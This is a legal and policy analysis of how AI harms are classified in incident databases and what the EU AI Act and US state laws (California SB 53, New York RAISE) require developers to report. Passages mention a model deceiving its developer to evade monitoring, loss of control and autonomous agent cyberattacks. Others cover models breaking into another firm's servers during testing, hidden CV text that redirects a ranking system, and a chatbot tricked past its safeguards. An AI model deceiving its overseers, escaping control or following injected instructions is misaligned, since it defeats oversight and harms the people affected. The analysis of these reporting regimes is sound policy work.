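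Published severity scales are just as varied. The OECD's reporting form has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Its monitor has used a simpler scale of hazard, injury and death, which is of little use for rating fraud or humiliation. The MIT tracker rates severity separately for 13 categories of harm, so an incident can score low for physical injury and high for financial loss. Any single level also has to combine several considerations. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* mentions how far a harm reaches, whether it can be reversed and whether it might happen again, and an incident can be severe in one respect and minor in the others.

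### One incident under two schemes

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which circulated in messaging groups. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded the case in a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. The OECD column below shows an unofficial classification of the same facts, using the options on the OECD's form.

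| Question | Jiao and colleagues | OECD form |
|---|---|---|
| What was the cause? | Malicious use, as the single primary failure | Overreliance and intentional misuse, plus any other option that applies |
| What harm did the girls suffer? | Harm to representation and dignity, through sexualization | Psychological, reputational and human-rights harm |
| Was there wider harm? | Yes, toxic content | The submitter can list the general public as affected |
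| How severe was it? | No graded level | Incident or serious incident, depending on how serious the rights violation was |

The two schemes differ most on psychological harm. Jiao and colleagues allow only one code for harm to the individual, and they chose dignity because the harm lay in how others saw the girls, not in anything the girls did with the app. On the OECD's form, a submitter could select both dignity and psychological harm. Someone counting psychological harm to children could therefore find the case under the OECD's scheme but would miss it under Jiao and colleagues' scheme.

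The schemes all classify this case as misuse, but the OECD's optional question about "unintended/wrongful" use is hard to answer because the use was wrongful but was also what the app was intended for. If a law defined misuse only as use outside a product's intended purpose, the app's developer could argue that nobody had misused it. In MIT's taxonomy, the case fits a subdomain that covers fraud and scams as well as humiliating or sexual imagery, so a count of that subdomain would combine the girls' case with financial scams.

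### How much of the record is misuse?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports in *How is AI harming us?* that its tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. The tracker's classifier labels about half of them as intentionally caused, and that share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. It labels only 2% as arising before deployment. Malicious actors are the largest domain, followed by system failures. Most of the malicious incidents involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. TIME reported that human-computer interaction incidents, including psychosis linked to ChatGPT, rose in 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

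In an earlier classification of 988 incidents, the share that counts as misuse depends on which field is used. The classification labelled 560 incidents unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 as other. It named a human as the main cause of 281 incidents and put 283 in the domain for malicious actors and misuse. Misuse therefore made up 42% of incidents by intent, but between 28% and 29% by either of the other measures. Only 289 incidents had a main cause other than AI, so at least 127 of the intentional ones must have had AI as their main cause, and those are not obviously cases of a person misusing a model.

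The mix may also depend on where a project looks for incidents. Of the same 988 incidents, 283 are in the malicious-actors domain, and fraud and disinformation account for 277 of those. The other six, less than 1% of the 988, cover cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. All 988 come from a database that relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, also label incidents by entity, intent, timing and domain, but they search millions of Chinese-language articles as well as the existing databases. A collection built that way could show a different share of misuse even if the incidents occurring worldwide were the same.

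### Do coders agree?

Even with the same reports and the same instructions, people often classify an incident differently. Jiao and colleagues had two coders independently classify a random sample of 150 incidents and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the coders agreed no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for type of harm and 0.67 for type of failure. By convention, researchers want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about causes as provisional. Agreement on the boundary between improper and malicious use was among the lowest, so a rule that exempts only one of them would be hard to apply consistently.

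Reviewers may agree even less about severity. In a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten incidents for ten types of harm. It measured their agreement with weighted kappa, a statistic similar to alpha that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Kappa was 0.31 for severity, which is conventionally considered "fair", and 0.56 for the risk level each incident would have under the EU AI Act.

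Ten incidents are too few to estimate those figures precisely, and a company would normally know more about its own incident than a reviewer can learn from press reports. A death is also easier to recognise than a serious loss of dignity. Still, two specialists disagreed this often when reading the same documents, so two companies with different documents and an interest in not reporting will probably disagree more.

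Several language models matched the reviewers' consensus on severity at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, but this is a modest achievement because the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models initially did worse than chance. The researchers then revised the instructions until the best model reached the human baseline, but they tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to others.

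### What raw counts leave out

Better coding would not make the counts reliable. Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts:

- Analysts define and group events inconsistently, so their totals are not comparable.
- A rising count may mean that AI systems have become more harmful or only that more people use them.
- Analysts may mistake missing data for an absence of harm.
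- Absolute numbers are very sensitive to what people choose to report.

The proposed remedy is adapted from epidemiology. An analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, states how good the evidence is, and draws no conclusion if the evidence is too weak. Comparing trends instead of totals also helps, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out.

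They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counted as harmful if the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Using figures from OpenAI and estimates of chatbot use, they calculated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of harmful ones rose from roughly 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from about 60% to a third. These are rough estimates that assume people use other chatbots much as they use ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per conversation fell.

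The databases contain almost no evidence of harm on that scale. The team found two matching incidents for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. In the OECD's monitor it found eight for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only three individual cases remained from the 77 after the team removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. Duplicates are common in the monitor partly because it processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about an old incident can become a new entry.

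### Why the databases cannot compare misuse with unsafe outputs

The number of incidents of a given kind in a database is roughly

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

Records of AI harm can't show whether misuse is more common than unsafe outputs, because nobody knows whether one is more likely to be recorded than the other, or by how much.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which an incident can be lost before it appears in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and disclose it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Differences in the chance of passing each stage multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse and unsafe outputs cause equal numbers of harms, but the chance of passing each stage is 80% for misuse and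 50% for unsafe outputs. About 26% of the misuse harms would reach the database, against 1.6% of those from unsafe outputs, so misuse would look nearly 17 times as common.

There is some reason to expect a bias in that direction, because a faked video of a celebrity is public, novel and easy to report on, while the pharmacy customer might never tell anyone that she asked a chatbot about her tablets. But the bias can also go the other way. The victim of a well-written scam may not know that a model wrote it, and a chatbot's shocking answer can go viral within hours. Without an independent measure of both kinds of harm, an analyst can't tell which effect is larger.

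Contributors also introduce bias. Agarwal and Nene found that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that its most common sources were American and European news outlets. If one prolific contributor became interested in deepfakes, the recorded share of misuse would rise even if the actual share had not changed.

Trends are somewhat more informative than totals, but only while the biases stay stable. The steady rise in intentional incidents since 2021 could reflect a real increase in fraud using cheap image and voice generators, or growing press interest in deepfakes. The date an incident enters a database is a poor guide to when it happened. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents from February to April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 from May to July, but some of these records describe older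 events.

For harms that are very common or very private, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run AI systems. These sources could measure bad medical answers fairly well, because a developer can sample its own conversations. They would measure misuse less accurately, because attackers hide their activity and failed attacks usually go unreported. The team applied its method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either.

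## What must be reported under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, obliges companies to report some incidents themselves, whereas public databases of AI incidents depend on journalists and volunteers. The Act contains two reporting duties, which share one definition of a "serious incident". Article 73 applies to providers (the Act's word for developers) of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

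The two duties treat misuse quite differently. The duty on models already applies, but the duty on high-risk systems will probably have no practical effect before December 2027.

### The four harms

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four results:

1. a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
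2. a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the running of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or to the environment.

All four describe harm that has already happened, so a near miss doesn't count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, issued for comment in September 2025, explains how the Commission would interpret each of them for high-risk systems.

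The Commission takes most of its list of serious harms to health from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness, impairment of a bodily function (even if temporary), and any condition that requires a hospital stay. A psychological disease also counts if it seriously impairs the person's daily life. The pharmacy customer's four nights in hospital clearly qualify, and one night probably would too. This partly addresses the complaint from Gomez and colleagues that developers have no measurable standard.

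A disruption of infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible to be reportable. The Commission would call it irreversible if, for example, physical infrastructure has to be rebuilt, patient records are lost for good, or a power substation is beyond repair and a replacement takes years. Like the OECD's definition, this would exclude a long blackout if engineers restored the power, although any resulting death could count under the first heading. If the company doesn't know within the two-day deadline whether the damage is permanent, the Commission sensibly expects an initial report anyway.

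The item on fundamental rights is the only one of the four without the word "serious". Taken literally, it would require a report even if an AI system led to just one unlawful loan refusal. The Commission argues that the reporting duty as a whole is about serious incidents, so only infringements that "significantly interfere" with protected rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

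The Commission has a practical reason for this limit, since authorities could otherwise receive many reports that require no action. But the limit isn't in the Act, and guidance cannot change the Act's meaning, which the EU's courts decide. The draft also doesn't define how many people count as a large scale. The arrest of one innocent person after a false face match is apparently not reportable, although a single death is. A cautious provider might report the arrest anyway.

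The Commission's draft would treat property damage as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is "not decisive", but it should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price, so 5% is a minimum and exceeding it is not enough. Damage to a €400 phone would have to exceed €20. Damage to a factory that cost €3 billion would have to exceed €150 million, so €100 million of damage would fall short. The draft also lists other considerations, such as cultural value and the effect on people's livelihoods, and a footnote mentions monetary value as a general factor. It doesn't explain how these fit with a minimum that applies "in any case".

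It is also unclear whether stolen money counts as property damage. The draft describes damage in terms of purchase price and "intended usability", which don't apply to savings. The Commission seems to have had machines and buildings in mind, although fraud is among the most common harms in the incident databases.

### Where Article 73 gives way to other laws

Several exemptions narrow the list further, so that companies don't have to report the same event twice when other EU laws already require a report. For example, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 73*, a provider whose high-risk system is a medical device has to report under the AI Act only infringements of fundamental rights. It reports physical injuries under the medical-device rules instead.

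If the pharmacy chatbot's advice on doses makes it a medical device, the woman's bleeding falls under that exemption. If it isn't a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers things like hiring, credit, policing and emergency triage, not a shop's question-and-answer service. Either way, nobody would have to report her injury under Article 73. The only other reporting duty in the AI Act that could apply is the one on the provider of the underlying model.

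A similar exemption covers providers of other high-risk systems who are subject to equivalent reporting duties. The Commission's draft applies it broadly. Operators of power grids, water supplies and similar services must already report major disruptions under two other EU laws, so the draft limits AI Act reports about AI systems in those sectors to violations of fundamental rights. One example is a system that rations electricity by repeatedly cutting off poor districts.

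With this reading, AI providers would have to report few incidents under the second of the four harms, because the AI systems most likely to disrupt critical infrastructure are the ones that help to run it. The reading also seems to exempt more providers than the Act does. The Act's exemption is for providers who are themselves under an equivalent duty, but the other laws mainly bind the electricity company, which is often only the AI provider's customer. The electricity company would have to report a failure, but the firm that built the software, and knows most about why it failed, would not. The draft is also inconsistent, because under an earlier passage AI providers should treat a disruption as a serious incident if it is irreversible, their system caused it, and their customer has reported it under one of those laws.

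Article 73 does not cover cars and aircraft because they have their own safety laws. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, also excluded industrial machinery, as the copy of the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The draft still lists machinery as covered. Article 73 now applies mostly to software that makes or informs decisions about people, plus a few products such as lifts and toys.

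### Which causes count

The Act doesn't define "incident". The Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to perform as well as the provider has stated. It says the distinction is not strict, and gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of either.

This already excludes some misuse. A system that writes an accurate letter for a swindler is working as intended, so the provider could say that there was no incident to report, whatever happened to the victim. But the draft also counts a recruitment system that discriminates, even though it may be doing what it learned in training, so the Commission does not seem to apply its own definition very strictly.

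The incident must have caused the harm. Under the Commission's but-for test, it is enough that the harm "in its concrete form" would probably not have occurred without the incident. That phrase may matter for misuse, because German criminal lawyers use it to stop defendants from arguing that somebody else would have done the same thing anyway. If the Commission's test is read the same way, a provider could not avoid reporting by showing that rival chatbots would also have helped a poisoner.

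The Commission counts an AI system as a cause even when it leads to harm indirectly, through a person's decision. In one of the examples, a system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on it and chooses the wrong treatment, and the patient suffers. In another, a system wrongly marks someone as a poor credit risk and a lender refuses the loan. The loan example is hard to reconcile with the draft's later requirement that infringements be large-scale, since it concerns one applicant.

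The Act requires less certainty about cause when the harm is worse. Under Article 73, a provider must normally report as soon as it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link.

### Does paragraph 14 give a usable line?

Paragraph 14 of the Commission's draft guidance limits direct and indirect causation to cases where people used the system in line with its "intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse". It excludes incidents due to "the wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

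The two halves conflict if "wrong" and "unexpected" are separate grounds for exclusion, because all misuse is wrong use. The sentence makes sense only if a use must be both wrong and unexpected to be excluded. Under that reading, whether misuse is excluded depends on whether it was foreseeable.

If a recruiter follows the instructions for a system that ranks job applications and it screens out women, that is intended use, so paragraph 14 doesn't rule out reporting. If another recruiter ignores an instruction to read every file and rejects everyone with a low score, that is misuse. But any provider should expect busy people to do this, so paragraph 14 doesn't rule out reporting here either. These cases are common, and the paragraph handles them properly.

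Suppose an applicant hides text in a CV telling the system to rank other candidates last. The applicant isn't a "system-user" in the ordinary sense, because the employer is the one using the system. The exclusion for users' errors therefore doesn't apply, and the only question is whether the provider could have foreseen the hidden text. It probably could, since hidden instructions are a well-known weakness of language models. But suppose the employer itself uses the system to work out which applicants are likely to be pregnant. Unlawful discrimination by an employer is foreseeable, but this particular method may not be. Abungu found the same difficulty in negligence law, and paragraph 14 doesn't resolve it.

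The draft also does not specify whether deliberate abuse can count as foreseeable misuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests that it can. It bans AI systems that make fake intimate images of real people without their consent, including general image generators that lack adequate safeguards. An explanatory passage tells providers to take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse, "including reasonably foreseeable circumvention" of their safeguards without significant technical modification. Someone who circumvents a safeguard to make such an image is acting deliberately. The passage concerns the ban and not a reporting duty, but it would be strange for the same phrase to cover deliberate abuse in one part of the Act but not in another.

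The Omnibus wording is also easier to apply. A provider can investigate, as a technical matter, whether someone had to modify a system significantly, but whether a use was "unexpected" depends partly on how much thought the provider had given to possible uses.

A more serious problem is that the exclusion works against one of the draft's aims. The Commission says reporting should give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns. When people first find a new way to do harm with a system, their use is unexpected. The provider can treat it as exempt until the method is familiar enough to count as foreseeable, which is too late for an early warning.

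The provider also makes the first judgment about what it expected. The Act partly checks this judgment by separately requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse in advance. A provider can't easily call a use unexpected if its own risk assessment describes it, but it can make that claim more easily if the assessment is less thorough.

Paragraph 14 is therefore usable when an employee is careless or a doctor trusts the system too much, but it is unreliable for deliberate or novel misuse. The Commission could fix much of this problem by deleting the second half of the sentence and asking providers to state in the report whether they had foreseen the use.

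### Final guidance and the start date

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its draft almost two months late and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus proposal later in November 2025, the Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The draft is the best available evidence of the Commission's views, but companies cannot rely on it as settled.

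DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined, which makes it hard for companies to build reporting procedures. An earlier academic commentary, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, had also questioned how anyone could assess seriousness uniformly. The draft addresses these objections unevenly. It is fairly concrete on health and irreversibility, but much less so on large-scale rights violations and unexpected use. The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to the comments it received.

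Article 73 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the start date is confusing because the Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems without mentioning Article 73. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, which determine what counts as high-risk and set most of the duties on providers and deployers. Article 73 was not postponed because it is in a different chapter. The postponed sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

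In practice, Article 73 applies to almost nothing yet, because it binds providers of high-risk systems and the provision that classifies systems as high-risk does not yet apply. Under the Omnibus, the Act will also apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. The natural reading is that no provider has to file an Article 73 report before December 2027, although the text isn't explicit. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise describes a delay for many high-risk systems but doesn't specifically mention incident reports.

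Under the rule on older systems, a hiring tool that a company starts selling to private employers in November 2027 could stay outside Article 73 permanently if the company never significantly redesigns it. Systems meant for public authorities get no permanent exemption, and their providers must comply by August 2030.

The Omnibus also changes who will receive some reports. Normally they go to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Under the amended Act, they go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, if the same company, or companies in the same group, built both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system based on it. Exceptions apply to regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing and a few other areas. An AI company that sells a hiring tool built on its own general-purpose model would report to the AI Office about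 both.

### The duty on general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Providers of models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents. They must also report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article itself sets no deadline in days and does not mention misuse.

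Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must still file the reports but has to show its compliance another way. Commitment 9, in the safety and security chapter, covers serious incidents, and its deadlines mostly follow Article 73.

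| What the AI led to | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Commitment 9 (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" of people's interests across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
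| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These are maximum periods. Under the Code, the period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. For example, a company that read about a poisoning in the newspaper would have nothing to report until it learned, perhaps a month later from the police, that the poisoner had used its chatbot. Under Article 73, the period starts when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident or, "where applicable", when the deployer does. The draft guidance would give deployers 24 hours to inform the provider, which would help with harms that only the deployer can see, but the Omnibus postponed the underlying duty on deployers.

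Signatories to the Code also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other businesses to report incidents to them.

The first report under Commitment 9 can be fairly simple. It covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, which model was involved and the evidence for its involvement, what the company has done, and what it recommends that the authorities do. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report, but sets no deadline for the complete one.

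The later reports must add a root-cause analysis describing the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs people used and any failure or circumvention of the company's safeguards. The company must also mention connected patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office can therefore learn about a near miss as background to a serious incident, but not through a separate report.

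The Commission has published a template for these reports. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, highlights the Commission's statement that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This assurance makes it easier for a company to report a user's crime.

### Misuse can be reportable

Commitment 9 has no equivalent of paragraph 14. It doesn't exempt unexpected use or make reporting depend on whether the user acted within the model's intended purpose. Its root-cause analysis covers circumvented safeguards, which would make little sense if incidents caused by circumventing them were exempt. The draft guidance can't supply such an exemption, since the Commission states that the document does not deal with general-purpose models.

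Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, and the poisoner tricks it into explaining how to make an overdose look natural. If the relative dies, the model's provider has ten days to report after learning that its model was involved, provided it establishes a causal link or thinks one reasonably likely. If the relative survives after a week in hospital, the provider has fifteen days, as it does for the woman who took three tablets by mistake. The Code requires the same report for misuse as for an unsafe output, and only what the provider writes about causes differs.

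Misuse is reportable only if one of the listed harms has occurred and the model contributed to it. A refused request for weapons advice is therefore not a serious incident. A company could still argue that a model which wrote an ordinary business letter for a swindler had no "incident or malfunctioning". If authorities rejected that argument, companies might have to report a very large number of frauds. The Code reduces this burden slightly by letting a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one, if they occur within the reporting period.

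The five-day deadline applies to cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in Article 3(49). If a thief copies a model's weights and does nothing with them, nobody has died and no critical infrastructure has been disrupted. One could call the theft serious harm to property, but the company still has its copy. The Code makes the breach reportable in its own right, which is sensible policy because stolen weights can't be recalled and the harm may come later. However, a company that hadn't signed the Code could argue that the Act itself requires no report.

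### A definition for systems, a duty for models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system, but Article 55 binds providers of models. A model is the trained component, and a system is a working product built around it, with an interface and other software. The pharmacy's chatbot is a system, and the model inside it came from another company. On a strict reading of the definition, it isn't clear what would count as a serious incident of a model.

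The Commission acknowledges that the Act defines "serious incident" only for systems. For models, it refers providers to Commitment 9 and to its separate guidelines on general-purpose AI. According to the Act's preamble, a provider should report when the "development or use" of a model with systemic risk causes a serious incident. Preambles don't create duties, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles, and this one shows fairly clearly that the lawmakers meant to include harm caused by models.

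The difference between a model and a system hardly matters for most harm, because a model can't do anything until someone connects it to other software, which usually creates a system. It matters more for stolen weights, since the theft need not involve a system, and for models that a company is still testing.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, focuses on models under test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a provider is someone who places a model on the market. It is therefore debatable whether a company must report harm from a model it has never released. In favour of a duty to report, the preamble mentions "development", the Code has signatories track incidents along a model's entire lifecycle, and the Commission's guidelines treat a company's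 work on a model before release as part of that lifecycle. These points support the duty fairly well for a model the company later releases, but less well for one it keeps for internal use or abandons.

OpenAI notified the AI Office in 2026 after models broke into another company's servers during testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases.

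Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of that month it had sent more than 30 providers requests for information about systemic risk, according to Huxiu. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU had been affected, according to a press report relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Complete incident reports should already have answered both questions, so the Commission either doubted the reports it had or was asking about events that the companies had not thought reportable.

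## What must be reported under US law?

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents, but three state laws do. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027 and share most of California's definitions. While the EU's rules cover almost any incident or malfunction that leads to a listed harm, the state laws mostly require both harm and a particular kind of event or conduct by the model. That requirement determines which misuse a developer must report.

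All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's unofficial copy, requires frontier developers to report incidents whatever their revenue. But California and New York can fine only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, for not reporting, so a smaller one could apparently ignore the duty without being fined.

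### The four kinds of critical safety incident

| What happens | Harm needed before a report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage (on the natural reading) |
| Loss of control of a model | A death or bodily injury |
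| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and a late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four categories.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth, deception, is reportable before anyone is harmed, but lawyers can dispute whether a given deception shows increased risk, as they have over OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

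The harm condition is hardest to defend when model weights are stolen. If the thief runs the stolen copy on their own computers, the developer may never learn that it has injured someone. If the thief uses it to steal from bank accounts, there is no bodily injury to report. The EU's Code of Practice avoids both problems by making the theft itself reportable within five days.

The laws cover some events that cause very little harm. If a developer lost control of an agent and the agent broke one person's wrist, that would be a critical safety incident, because the injury need not be serious. The threshold of 50 casualties applies only to catastrophic risk.

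The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company must report an incident that falls short of mass harm. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, and the reportable event is "harm resulting from the materialization" of that risk. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that could have killed hundreds, but the attack kills three. A cautious company might report it, since some of the foreseen harm did occur. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties has materialised only when there are more than 50 casualties.

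### Which conduct counts as a catastrophic risk

The size of the harm is only half of the definition. The harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
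- evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with weapons is plainly misuse, because a person wants the weapon and the model assists. The laws therefore don't exempt misuse as such. If a terrorist group killed 60 people with a pathogen that a model had helped it to make, the developer would have to report this, even though the group chose the goal and took every physical step. (The laws don't define "expert-level", so the company would have to judge how good the help was.)

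Evading control is the model's own conduct. The item on cyberattacks and crimes covers such conduct when an agent attacks on its own initiative, and probably also covers misuse, when a person orders an agent to attack and then leaves it alone.

The crimes on the list are also hard to apply to AI, because whether a human has committed them generally depends on the person's state of mind. An AI agent managing a hospital's equipment might mistakenly switch off the ventilators and kill 60 patients. A human who made the same mistake would not normally have committed murder, so the company could argue that the event isn't on the list. The outcome would depend on how a court applied a test of human intent to software, and the laws contain no guidance on that.

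Ordinary unsafe outputs, such as the pharmacy chatbot's advice, are not on the list. Separate laws deal with some harm from chatbots.

### A cyberattack that a person directs

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to attack a company that runs computer systems for hospitals. The model finds the weaknesses and writes the code. Gang members choose the targets, check the code and launch each stage themselves. Hospitals lose access to their records for a week, 60 patients die, and the damage comes to $2 billion.

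The harm exceeds both thresholds, but the developer probably doesn't have to report it in any of the three states. Nobody stole the model's weights, and the model neither deceived its developer nor escaped anyone's control. The attack didn't involve a listed weapon, and although it was a cyberattack, humans oversaw it constantly.

A company deciding whether to file a report would have good grounds for rejecting the argument that the gang must have got around the model's safeguards, so the model was no longer under its developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading" control, and this model followed its users' instructions. If every successful circumvention counted as evasion, the condition about human oversight would have little effect, because most serious attacks using a well-guarded model would qualify anyway. A court could still accept the argument,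 since these laws don't define "loss of control".

If the gang's leader had instead told an agent to break into the company and demand a ransom, then ignored it for three days, the attack would probably have had no "meaningful" oversight, and the developer would have to report it. So the more a person contributes to an attack, the less likely it is to be reportable. This makes sense if the purpose of reporting is to learn about autonomous AI, but much less if the purpose is also to learn what models help people to do, as the item on weapons suggests.

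In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill in its last weeks, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defends the list on the basis of marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. The committee argues that each item used to require expert knowledge. A large cyberattack, for example, once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses on its own. But a gang without such an expert gains just as much when it supervises the model as when it doesn't, so the committee's reasoning supports covering assisted attacks as well as autonomous ones.

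### What the definition excludes

A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information in a model's output that the public could already get elsewhere in "substantially similar" form, not counting what other foundation models would provide. This exclusion is a rough test of uplift. A developer can't claim it by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer.

The exclusion is harder to apply when the facts are public but scattered. Someone planning to make a pathogen might need details from thirty scientific papers. A model could select, correct and organise those details into a plan that isn't publicly available. The committee's analysis suggests that this counts as a risk, because it contrasts a search engine that finds information about pathogens with a model that synthesises it and guides the user. But the law leaves the developer to decide what "substantially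 similar" means, and that decision determines whether a report is required.

Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. The exclusion would apply if the gang had attacked the hospitals with ordinary hacking tools and used a model only to translate the ransom note. It adds little to the main definition, which already requires a material contribution, but it helps companies whose models run inside other firms' products by confirming that a model's presence alone doesn't meet that requirement. The laws don't define how much help is material.

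The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include a lawful military operation. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

### How the thresholds were set

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required many more reports. The same Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of the bill contains the wording that legislators later changed.

| | Bill in early July 2025 | Law as enacted |
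|---|---|---|
| Casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Events that can be added together | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable in itself | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
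| Loss of control | Death, injury, or damage to money or property | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable in itself | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

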